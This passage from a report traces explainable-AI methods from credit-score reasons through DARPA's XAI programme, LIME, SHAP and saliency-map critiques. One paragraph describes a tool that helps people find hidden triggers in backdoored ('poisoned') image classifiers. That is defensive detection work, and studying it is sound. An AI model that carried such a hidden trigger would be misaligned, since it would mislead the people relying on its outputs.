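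Bücker and colleagues tested both kinds of model directly on the same borrowers, 2,615 people whose records they had held back from training. They compared their scorecard with boosted trees, random forests, support vector machines (another method that is usually hard to read) and two systems that build models automatically. To their surprise, the complex models were only slightly more accurate than the scorecard. The most accurate model was a logistic regression that used smooth curves in place of the scorecard's steps, so it was still a sum of separate terms. The additive model in the pneumonia study had a similar advantage over its opaque competitors.

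Bücker and colleagues attribute the result to the simple, tabular data and to their careful preparation of it, in which an analyst checked the bands for each variable by hand and merged those that made no business sense. They expect machine learning to do better as lenders start using records of individual payments, which have too many variables for anyone to prepare this way.

The requirement to give reasons probably did little to reduce lenders' accuracy on conventional credit-file data. That conclusion rests on one dataset, however, and a small difference in accuracy can be worth a lot of money to a lender with millions of accounts. The test also came decades after Falcon, and it cannot show what lenders might have achieved in the 1990s if the law had left them free to experiment with other kinds of data.

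### Where the reasons fell short

The Senate's promise is graded "kept in a narrower form" because applicants could learn where their credit was deficient, but under the commentary, lenders did not have to explain how.

This omission could be seriously misleading. Taylor described a real scorecard that gave 39 points to people who had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 points for six to 17 months, and 27 points for 18 months to about three and a half years. The score did not return to 39 until seven and a half years. Moving house would therefore have gained 12 points for someone who had been at an address for two years, but if they were refused credit with "length of residence" as the reason, they would naturally assume that it was best to stay put.

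A factor in a credit score is also not necessarily a cause of default. Bücker and colleagues give the example of loans with a second borrower. If lenders have tended to ask for a second borrower when the first looked risky, those loans will have a worse record, and the model will score them lower. An applicant could then raise the score by removing the co-borrower, which would make the loan less safe. As with the asthma rule, the pattern in the data is real but results from earlier decisions.

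Even a sound reason may be hard to act on. Barocas and colleagues consider an applicant whose income is too low. Moving to a better-paid job would raise the applicant's income but reset their length of employment. The lender may score that too, so the applicant could be refused again. Waiting for a raise in the current job would improve both. The notice also doesn't have to say how large the shortfall was. "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" is an acceptable reason, though the applicant must then guess whether another $5,000 would have been enough.

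In the worked example, the maximum method fits the commentary less well than the average method, but it is more useful in one respect because it ranks first something the applicant could change. The applicant could recover 24 points by going eleven months without another credit check. The average method identifies what set the applicant apart from other people, which is closer to a justification of the refusal than to advice.

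Applicants could not work this out for themselves, because the points tables stayed secret. Capon (1978), in *Discrimination in Screening of Credit Applicants*, warned that a points system could be objective and still discriminate arbitrarily against individuals. An applicant had little chance of detecting this from a single notice, which did not show how the lender had treated anyone else. Barocas and colleagues point out that lenders could make the reasons more useful by giving more of them, or by letting people try out changes to their applications. But an outsider with enough of these answers could reconstruct the model, and Barocas and colleagues doubt that firms would accept that. Lenders that later adopted machine learning could keep using the same short notices and had no legal duty to reveal the model.

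## Deep learning and the promise of explainable AI, 2012 to 2017

In 2012, a neural network won the main contest for recognising objects in photographs by a wide margin. Technology companies soon put similar networks into products such as photo search and speech recognition, which the duty to explain credit refusals did not cover. Some people who built the networks openly said that they did not understand them. Researchers and funders began to promise explanations, and DARPA, the US defence research agency, promised them by a specific date.

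### Networks that won on accuracy

The contest, ImageNet, gave every team the same set of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories to train on. A model had five guesses at each new photograph and erred only if all five were wrong. The 2010 winner had an error rate of 28.2%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). In 2012, a University of Toronto team led by Geoffrey Hinton won with 16.4%, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up. The winning network had 60 million adjustable numbers. The contest's organisers called the win a turning point in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), and the vast majority of entrants in 2013 used the same kind of network. By 2015 the best error rate was 3.57%, compared with about 5% for a trained person.

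Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wrote that there was still "little insight" into how these networks worked or why they performed so well, so researchers had to improve them by trial and error. As a partial remedy, they offered a way to display the patterns that activated particular parts of a network. The winners of the 2013 contest used it to choose the design of their networks, so even this limited view was useful to engineers.

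Companies deployed deep learning without waiting for a better explanation of how it worked. Speech recognition came first, in 2012, and photo search soon followed, according to Scientific American's *Springtime for AI*. In May 2013 Google showed a service that let people search their own unlabelled photographs for thousands of things, such as flowers or jet skis (Rosenberg, 2013, *Improving Photo Search*). LeCun (2015), who directed AI research at Facebook, told a conference that two networks examined each of the 700 million photographs uploaded to Facebook every day, one looking for objects and the other for faces. He added that Tesla's autopilot used the same type of network. Steering errors are more serious than wrong photo labels because they can kill someone.

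A steering error had given an early warning. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student, trained a network to drive a Humvee, and it swerved as it approached a bridge. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016) reports that Pomerleau found the cause only after extensive testing. The network had been using roadside grass to determine the direction of the road, and this method failed at the bridge.

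In the same article, Jeff Clune of the University of Wyoming said that "even though we make these networks", researchers were no closer to understanding them than to understanding a human brain. Michael Tyka, a programmer at Google, asked whether people had really understood anything and answered, "Not really—the network has." Joel Dudley led the team behind Deep Patient, an experimental network at Mount Sinai in New York that learned from 700,000 patients' records to predict 90 diseases. He told the journalist Will Knight, for *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI* (2017), "We can build these models, but we don't know how they work."

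Some researchers did not think this opacity ruled out using the networks. Pierre Baldi of the University of California, Irvine, pointed out that people trust their own brains without knowing how they work. Dudley wanted to know when a system fails rather than how it reasons. He was content with a black box as long as clinical trials showed that it was safe, because many drugs are black boxes too.

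### Assurances that explanations would come

Others expected the networks themselves to become explainable. In February 2016, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin of the University of Washington announced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, a method that, they wrote, "can explain the predictions of any classifier or regressor in a faithful way". (A classifier chooses a category and a regressor predicts a number.) They had already built LIME, so their claim can be checked immediately.

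Most of the assurances were looser. In August 2017, Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI* said that a "full-fledged fix is still years away" but that promising plans were emerging. Alan Fern of Oregon State University, who led one of the teams that DARPA funded, doubted that anyone could ever have perfect confidence in software, but he said researchers could do much more to ensure that a system was "doing the right thing for the right reasons". His team planned to train a second network to pick out the activity that mattered most in the first, because a record of every node's activity would be "completely uninterpretable to a human".

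Trevor Darrell, who led a DARPA team at Berkeley, was more confident. MindBlog (2017) quoted him from a New York Times Magazine article that November: "The solution to explainable A.I. is more A.I." The start-up Bonsai had a commercial reason to offer something similar, because many customers, according to its chief executive, Mark Hammond, "have reservations about turning over decisions to a black box". The company was developing a programming language that would let people teach a network step by step. The European Union had also added legal pressure in 2016 by adopting data-protection rules that Scientific American took to include a right to an explanation.

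None of these remarks includes a date or a test. In Nerlich's terms, they are closer to descriptions of a technology's potential than to commitments that someone could break.

### What DARPA undertook to do

DARPA's programme made the clearest promise of the period, because it specified what users would learn, how evaluators would test this and when the work would end. The call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, appeared on 10 August 2016. Its goal was a set of machine learning methods that would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The intended users included an intelligence analyst deciding which of a system's recommendations to pursue and a test operator deciding how to use an autonomous system on future missions.

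The next day, the programme's manager presented the plan to researchers who might apply. The slides, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), listed six questions that current systems left users asking, and six things users could say if the programme succeeded. The last column below matches each pair to one of the four senses of "explained".

| Before: the user asks | After: the user can say | Sense of "explained" |
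|---|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | I understand why | Reasons for a decision |
| Why not something else? | I understand why not | Reasons for a decision |
| When do you succeed? | I know when you succeed | When the system fails |
| When do you fail? | I know when you fail | When the system fails |
| When can I trust you? | I know when to trust you | When the system fails |
| How do I correct an error? | I know why you erred | Reasons for a decision |

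Half of the list is about when to rely on a system, which is much more than a lender has to tell a rejected applicant. The list does not include an account of the mechanism or a theory of training. The two items in the last pair don't quite match, since a user may know why an error happened and still be unable to correct it. Gunning's slides mark correction as "perhaps", and DARPA warned in its call that it might not be possible to achieve every capability, and that correction was the least likely.

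Gunning's (2017) update, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, illustrated the aim with a photograph of a cat. The "today" system answers "cat" with a probability of 0.93. The "tomorrow" system adds that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws, and it displays a telling feature. Such explanations give the reasons for a decision, but a user could read many of them without learning which photographs the system gets wrong.

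Another slide charted learning methods by accuracy and explainability, with deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable, and decision trees as the reverse. DARPA called this an "inherent tension", but the chart was "notional" and did not plot measurements. Evidence for the tension at the time varied with the kind of data. Neural networks were far more accurate than other methods on photographs, but Caruana and colleagues had shown in 2015 that a readable additive model could match or beat opaque ones on tabular data about pneumonia patients.

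DARPA wanted more explainable methods that stayed accurate, and it suggested three strategies:

- Deep explanation: modify deep networks so that they learn features people can recognise, or train a second network to produce explanations.
- Interpretable models: develop methods that learn a more readable structure, such as a short list of rules.
- Model induction: experiment on a finished model from outside and infer a simpler approximation, as LIME does and as TREPAN had done in the 1990s.

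Six of the eleven teams that DARPA chose to build systems worked on deep explanation. Gunning's update illustrates one version with a sentence that identifies a downy woodpecker by its black and white colouring and the red spot on its crown. Such a sentence could describe the bird accurately without describing how the network identified it, since the network might have relied on the tree trunk behind the bird.

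The schedule ran for four years from May 2017. In the first phase, of 18 months, each team would demonstrate its system on a problem it had proposed itself. In the second, of 30 months, all the teams would work on common problems defined by a government evaluator, and they would deliver their software by the end of the programme in May 2021. Gunning wanted to avoid a "unique, tailored" problem for each project, and hoped that the common ones might grow into an open international competition. Shared problems would have made the teams' results comparable, as ImageNet had done for image recognition. By November 2017 the candidate problems included answering questions about pictures, recognising activities in video, playing strategy games and controlling simulated vehicles. Two years later the plan seemed looser, with *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019)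 describing second-phase problems "selected by the system developers and the XAI evaluator".

Gunning expected each team to cost about $800,000 to $2 million a year. For eleven teams over four years, that comes to between $35 million and $88 million. DARPA also paid for a twelfth team to study the psychology of explanation.

The evaluators planned to judge explanations by their effect on people. Some users would work with explanations, some without, some with partial explanations and some with a conventional system. The evaluators would ask users how satisfied they were, test whether they could predict what the system would do, and measure how well they did the task. These tests were more demanding than asking whether an explanation sounded convincing, and a false explanation would often lead users to predict wrongly. But the evaluators did not plan to measure faithfulness separately. Jacovi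 and Goldberg's imaginary system, which gave false but helpful highlights, would do well on task performance. DARPA even suggested in its call that model induction might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations.

### Saliency maps: which pixels the score is sensitive to

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made heat maps from a network's gradients. An image network gives each photograph a score for every category, such as "dog". The gradient for a pixel is the rate at which the dog score changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. If raising the pixel's value by 0.01 raises the score by 0.05, the gradient is 5. A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, and the map shows the largest of the three gradients, ignoring plus and minus signs:

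saliency of pixel (i, j) = the maximum over colours c of |∂S / ∂I(i, j, c)|

Here S is the dog score and I(i, j, c) is the value of colour c at pixel (i, j). The calculation is quick because a single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every pixel.

The gradient measures the effect of tiny changes, so it can misrepresent what the score depends on. Suppose a score is the sum of two pixel values but cannot exceed 1, and both pixels have the value 1. A slight change to either leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero and the map is blank, even though setting both pixels to 0 would reduce the score to 0. Because the map omits the gradient's sign, it also cannot show whether a highlighted pixel counted for or against "dog".

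Simonyan and colleagues made modest claims. They wanted to rank pixels by their influence on the network's score for a category, and they used the resulting maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network had learned only from category labels, not object locations.

### LIME: a simple imitation of the model near one case

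LIME imitates a model only on inputs similar to a single case, whereas TREPAN tried to imitate a whole network with one decision tree. A much simpler imitation may be good enough for such a narrow range of inputs. LIME first divides the case into parts a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. It then makes thousands of variants by removing parts at random, and runs each variant through the model.

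Variants that resemble the original count for more. If D is the distance between the original x and a variant z, the weight is

weight(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A variant at a distance of half σ gets a weight of 0.78, while one at twice σ gets only 0.02. LIME then looks for a simple model g, a weighted sum of a few parts, that comes as close as possible to the opaque model f on these variants. To do this, it minimises

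the sum over all variants of weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The explanation is the list of parts in g and their weights. If a model has diagnosed a patient with flu, the explanation might show sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether such explanations could expose a bad model. They deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's highlighted patches, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

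Another experiment used a classifier that sorted online messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was 94% accurate on messages from the same collection, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. Its accuracy on new web pages was only 57.3%. A second classifier, trained after the researchers had removed many of the misleading words, scored lower on the original collection (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). People recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, could usually tell from the explanations which classifier would do better on the web pages, even though the other one had scored higher on the original collection.

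These results are useful, but both classifiers had flaws that a person could recognise from a patch of snow or a stray word, and LIME cannot show every kind of flaw. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of patches will explain why, because the tone covers the whole image. They also conceded that if a model behaves in a complicated way even on inputs similar to the one being explained, there "may not be a faithful explanation" of this simple form.

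"Why Should I Trust You?: Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier" tested LIME's faithfulness directly on models simple enough that the researchers knew which words each one used. Each model relied on at most ten words for any prediction, and LIME found more than 90% of those words on average. That is good evidence that LIME's explanations were faithful for simple models. For a network with millions of weights, there was no list of true reasons to compare against, so the evidence that LIME could run on "any classifier" was stronger than the evidence that its explanations would be faithful.

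### SHAP: dividing the output among the inputs

In May 2017, Lundberg and Lee, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a group's winnings among its members. The rule adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each addition changes the output, and averages the changes over every possible order. For n inputs, the share of input i is its Shapley value:

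φᵢ = the sum over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

S stands for each possible group of inputs other than i, including the empty group, and |S| is its size. The first bracket is the fraction of orderings of the inputs in which exactly that group comes before i. The second is the change in the output when i joins the group.

In one of Lundberg and Lee's examples, a model gives a sickness score of 5 to someone with only a fever or only a cough, 2 to someone with both and 0 to someone with neither. For a patient with both, the symptoms can be considered in two orders.

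| Order | Change from fever | Change from cough | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 0 to 5: +5 | 5 to 2: −3 | 2 |
| Cough first | 5 to 2: −3 | 0 to 5: +5 | 2 |
| Average | +1 | +1 | 2 |

Each symptom's share is 1, and together they make up the score of 2. Without the fever, the score would rise from 2 to 5, but a patient told that fever "contributed +1" could easily expect it to fall. A Shapley value averages an input's effect over situations that include ones the patient is not in, so it does not predict what happens when one input changes. A rejected borrower looking for advice could make the same mistake.

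Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up a contribution from each input, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The contributions must add up to the model's output, an absent input must have a contribution of zero, and an input's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the input matters at least as much in every situation. They also showed that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values with a particular set of weights.

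The proof does not define what it means for an input to be absent. Most models cannot run with a blank in place of a patient's age, so SHAP averages the model's output over plausible values. The contributions therefore add up to the difference between the prediction for this case and an average prediction. If the model is a weighted sum of inputs that vary independently, each contribution is the weight times the input's difference from its average. On a credit scorecard, this amounts to counting the points an applicant lost relative to the average.

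Exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, because even 30 inputs form more than a billion groups. SHAP programs therefore sample the groups, and often treat the inputs as independent of one another, so they can end up running the model on people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

Lundberg and Lee also asked people online to divide the credit in two small examples, including the sickness score. SHAP's results matched their answers much more closely than the rival methods' results did. These people knew exactly how the model worked, so the experiment tested whether the division seemed fair to them, not whether SHAP could reveal how a large network works.

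### What the three methods offered

All three methods address the borrower's question, about the reasons for one output, and each gives only part of the answer.

| Method | Reasons for one output | When the system fails | Mechanism | Theory of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Where the score is sensitive to small changes | Not claimed | Not claimed | Not claimed |
| LIME | Which parts matter in a simple imitation of the model | Claimed in part, through selected examples | Not claimed | Not claimed |
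| SHAP | How far each input moves the output from an average | Not claimed | Not claimed | Not claimed |

A saliency map that highlights a dog's head does not show whether the network responded to the ears, the fur or the collar. LIME and SHAP can work entirely from a model's inputs and outputs, so they do not describe its internal computations. It would be unfair to call the methods failures for this, but people who used them to argue that models were no longer black boxes claimed more than the inventors had.

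LIME came closest to meeting the other half of DARPA's list, knowing when a system fails. Ribeiro and colleagues added a procedure that selects a few varied cases, so that someone with limited time can judge the whole model from the explanations of those cases. This could alert a user that the classifier relied on the snow behind the wolves. The user would still have to test the classifier on wolves photographed without snow to find out how often it was wrong.

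## What happened when explanation methods were tested, 2018 to 2025

From 2018, researchers found ways to test explanations without first knowing a model's true reasons. They scrambled networks to see whether the explanations changed, compared several methods on the same prediction, and worked out mathematically what a list of contributions can reveal. Meanwhile, DARPA's teams tested explanations on thousands of people.

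### Saliency maps of scrambled networks

If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, then destroying what it learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways. First they replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer after another, starting nearest the output. After each step they compared the new map with the original. Then they trained a new network on pictures with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

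The plain gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which draws a coarser heat map from one of the network's last layers. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were random.

Some other methods multiply the gradient by the picture, so the picture's outlines appear in the map regardless of what the network has learned. In one example, a bird was still recognisable in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomised, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer had any relation to the original one. A person looking at the map could easily have accepted it as an explanation.

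Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using a trained network. Its outlines looked very similar to some of the saliency maps. Looking at saliency maps is a poor way to judge them, because an outline of a dog seems a sensible explanation for the answer "dog" even when it comes from an edge detector.

A map can pass these tests by changing with the weights and still misdescribe the network. Failing them may not be conclusive either, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Researchers still use the original test, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier.

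The warning about appearances has held up better than the ranking of methods. *Feature salience* (2026) reports that explanations highlight what stands out in an image more than what is informative for the task. Brain lesions often stand out on a scan, so an explanation that highlights one may be right by coincidence. The paper therefore recommends re-evaluating earlier studies that reported success.

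### Six methods, one prediction

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One data scientist recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

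To measure the problem, Krishna and colleagues compared the inputs that two methods ranked highest. Suppose one method's top five inputs for a prediction of rearrest are, in order, age, prior crimes, sex, race and time in jail, and the other's are prior crimes, age, sex, race and type of charge. Four of the five appear in both lists, so "feature agreement" is 0.8. Only sex and race are in the same position in both, so "rank agreement" is 0.4.

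"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" applied six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, to four datasets. The rearrest data had only seven inputs, so any two methods' lists of the five most important had to share at least three, a feature agreement of 0.6. Rankings of all seven inputs were more informative. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were roughly reversed for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement), but two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

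Two explanations can disagree and both be true. For the patient with a fever and a cough, SHAP gives the fever a contribution of +1, even though removing the fever would raise the score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many apparent failures to researchers' unstated choices, such as what to compare a case with, or to the use of a method for a question it was not designed to answer. This is a reasonable defence of the methods, but it only helps people who know which question they want answered.

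A second study, by Krishna and colleagues, suggests that many practitioners do not check whether an explanation is faithful to the model. The study showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose a standard version of SHAP 66.7% of the time and a method that multiplies gradients by inputs 7.0% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was. Another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition, which is a test of plausibility. Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb to choose, five had no way to choose, and two tried to measure faithfulness. The sample is small, but none of them described an established procedure.

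*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. Users would then see fewer conflicting explanations, although two methods can agree and both be unfaithful to the model. In *Unifying VXAI* (2025), Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues found 362 publications on how to score explanations. They sorted the measures into 41 groups and concluded that the field still had no standard procedure and no consensus on which measures to use.

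### What a SHAP value leaves open

A rejected applicant who learns that income contributed +10 to a score may want to know whether a higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that SHAP cannot in general be used to answer this kind of question.

In an invented example, two lenders score an applicant on a single input, an income of $50,000. Both lenders use the same two people for comparison.

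| Income | Lender A's score | Lender B's score |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 (comparison) | 20 | 80 |
| $50,000 (the applicant) | 60 | 60 |
| $70,000 (comparison) | 80 | 20 |

SHAP's contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the comparison group's average, which is 50 for both lenders, so income contributes +10 in both cases. But if scores change steadily between the incomes in the table, a rise to $60,000 would increase the applicant's score to 70 at lender A and reduce it to 40 at lender B. The contribution is correct for both lenders, but the applicant can't learn about this difference from it. Few lenders would penalise income like this, but a factor's effect can change direction on real scorecards. On the one Taylor described, people lost points for length of residence before they gained them.

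The theorem covers every method with two properties. The method must be "complete", meaning that the contributions add up as above. It must also be "linear", so that when a model is a sum of separate terms, one for each input, each input's contribution depends only on its own term. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The models must be flexible enough to bend, as neural networks are. Now take any rule for judging, from the contribution alone, whether the score rises or falls as an input increases. Call its accuracy on the rising model where it does worst R, and its accuracy on the falling model where it does worst F. Then

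R + F ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing. The proof works because a contribution depends partly on how the model treats cases far from the applicant. Someone can always change how the model treats those distant cases until the contribution comes out the same, without changing its behaviour near the applicant.

This result covers the worst case, and the explanations might be more reliable for models trained in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore looked at average cases too. For simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a picked at random, they proved that the sign of the contribution can be wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, moved inputs up and down by a tenth of their range, and compared the changes in output with what the explanations implied. SHAP and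 integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing, although that test used single pixels, which few users would ask about.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival, which does not follow. Changing the input and running the model again is more reliable. For ten inputs, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the cases in which a 5% change matters, with no false alarms, provided the model's output cannot jump too abruptly. But the number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs.

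*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) later proved a similar limit for much simpler functions, in which a single group of inputs is correlated, and proposed scoring inputs in groups instead.

The theorem does not apply to LIME, because LIME's contributions need not add up in this way. Ribeiro and colleagues claimed in 2016 that LIME could explain "any classifier" faithfully. Even so, their claim gets the grade "kept in a narrower form", because nobody has shown that LIME is faithful for classifiers in general.

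### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in a 2019 journal paper that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She reasoned that a perfectly faithful explanation would be equal to the original model, so nobody would need the original, while a less faithful one must be wrong somewhere and may leave out what matters. In one of her examples, the map of evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky is nearly identical to the map for a transverse flute.

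An explanation also doesn't fix the practical problems of a complicated model. COMPAS, which predicts rearrest, needs more than 130 entries for each defendant. If staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of the forms will contain an error. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who cannot see the model may not realise this.

The usual defence of opaque models is that they are more accurate. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, and cites DARPA's chart as an example of blind belief in it. Her best-known counterexample comes from Broward County, Florida, where a program called CORELS searched for the best short list of rules. It predicts that someone will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

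- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

The rules predict no arrest for everyone else. They were about as accurate as COMPAS, but this is limited evidence about neural networks because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin's more relevant evidence is that standard machine learning methods did no better than interpretable ones at predicting rearrest.

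Her work on New York City's electrical grid suggests how an interpretable model can even be more accurate than an opaque one. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. But because the team could understand the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. Their most accurate final models were small and readable.

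The main objection is that this evidence comes mostly from tables, such as records of rearrest, credit and pneumonia, whose columns already mean something to people. Photographs have no such columns, and deep networks had beaten older methods on them by a wide margin. Rudin accepts this, and for images she claims only that designers can build "some forms of interpretability" into a network without losing accuracy, which is far less than being able to read three rules. She also wrote that she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that required a fully opaque model, but the fields she listed were healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, where much of the data is tabular. Her claim that interpretable models need not be less accurate is well supported for tables of meaningful data but largely unproven elsewhere.

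A second reply is that even an incomplete explanation can help developers find faults, because they can check what it suggests. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, by DARPA's Matt Turek, describes a tool from Carnegie Mellon University for detecting "poisoned" image classifiers, which someone has trained to give wrong answers whenever a hidden trigger appears in the picture. The tool helps a person guess what the trigger looks like. The person then adds it to other pictures and sees whether the classifier fails, so a wrong guess wastes only some time. In September 2020, people using the tool did better than the automated detectors of the time.

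Developers may be the main audience for explanations. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a survey by Bhatt and colleagues in which organisations often used explanations only for internal troubleshooting. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, want the field to give up explaining opaque models to users, but they still count debugging among the uses of these tools. Rudin objects that developers then have to troubleshoot two models, the original and the explanation. The scrambling tests are also relevant to debugging, because a map that stays the same when the weights are random cannot help anyone find a fault in the weights.

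### What DARPA's programme delivered

DARPA had promised explanations to the people who use AI systems as well as those who build them. Its Explainable AI programme ended in 2021, as planned. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, count about 12,700 participants in the programme's studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, and the others worked on their own, for example through online platforms.

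Participants preferred systems that gave explanations. According to Turek, who took over the programme in 2019, explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. They were more useful when the AI was wrong, and especially useful in unusual cases. But the effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse.

*From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which Alan Fern's team at Oregon State University had 124 people watch an AI play a simple battle game. Some saw saliency maps, some saw bars showing the rewards the AI expected from each possible move, some saw both, and some saw neither. Only the people who saw both described the AI's reasoning significantly better than those who had no explanation. Participants also tried to predict the AI's next move at 14 points in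 the game. Results in every group were highly inconsistent and showed no sign of improving over time.

The same team later borrowed the after-action review from the US Army. In a more complicated game, participants predicted what would happen, watched it, and then explained why it had happened. Dodge and colleagues compared these participants with people who didn't follow the procedure. The group that used the procedure found more of the AI's flaws and was more often right when it reported one. Both groups had the same explanations, so the improvement came from how people used them.

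A team working on systems that answer questions about pictures reports in *Reframing Explanation as an Interactive Medium* that showing explanations beside the answers had "limited positive effects". The team turned to explanations that users could edit to change the system's behaviour.

Newer studies suggest why the results varied so much. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether texts were positive or negative, and explanations made little difference because they added little useful information to what people already had. Writing explanations to persuade did not help in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). Of the 80 people who saw only an AI's prediction, 24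 were more accurate than the AI. The proportion was similar with a neutral explanation from a language model and lower with a persuasive one.

The table compares DARPA's 2016 plan with the outcome. The first six rows list what users were supposed to be able to say.

| Aim in 2016 | Outcome by 2021 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| "I understand why" | Users preferred explanations, but the effects on understanding were uneven | Kept in a narrower form |
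| "I understand why not" | In Oregon State's first game, bars compared the chosen move with the alternatives | Kept in a narrower form |
| "I know when you succeed" | Radiologists could predict the answers of one system for detecting collapsed lungs | Kept in a narrower form |
| "I know when you fail" | A structured review helped people find flaws in a game-playing AI | Kept in a narrower form |
| "I know when to trust you" | Trust in a self-driving system rose when users could give it advice | Missed |
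| "I know why you erred" | People could find hidden triggers in poisoned classifiers | Kept in a narrower form |
| More explainable models that stay accurate | Some explanation techniques raised accuracy, in one case from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds | Kept in a narrower form |
| Common test problems for all teams | Each team kept its own problems, and evaluators scored the design of its user studies | Replaced by another aim |
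| A computational model of explanation | The psychology team produced descriptive models only | Missed |
| A software toolkit | DARPA published a collection of code, papers and lessons | Kept |

The grade for trust is the most debatable. DARPA wanted users to trust systems appropriately, which means trusting them when they are right and doubting them when they are wrong. Turek reports that trust rose, but that is good only if the systems deserved it. The finding that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong suggests some progress toward DARPA's goal, so someone could argue for a milder grade.

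Gunning, Vorm and colleagues argue that dropping the common problems was justified because exploring many approaches in many fields was more valuable. With the new scoring system, evaluators could judge whether a team had run a sound experiment, but not whose explanations worked best, which they could have judged if teams had worked on shared problems.

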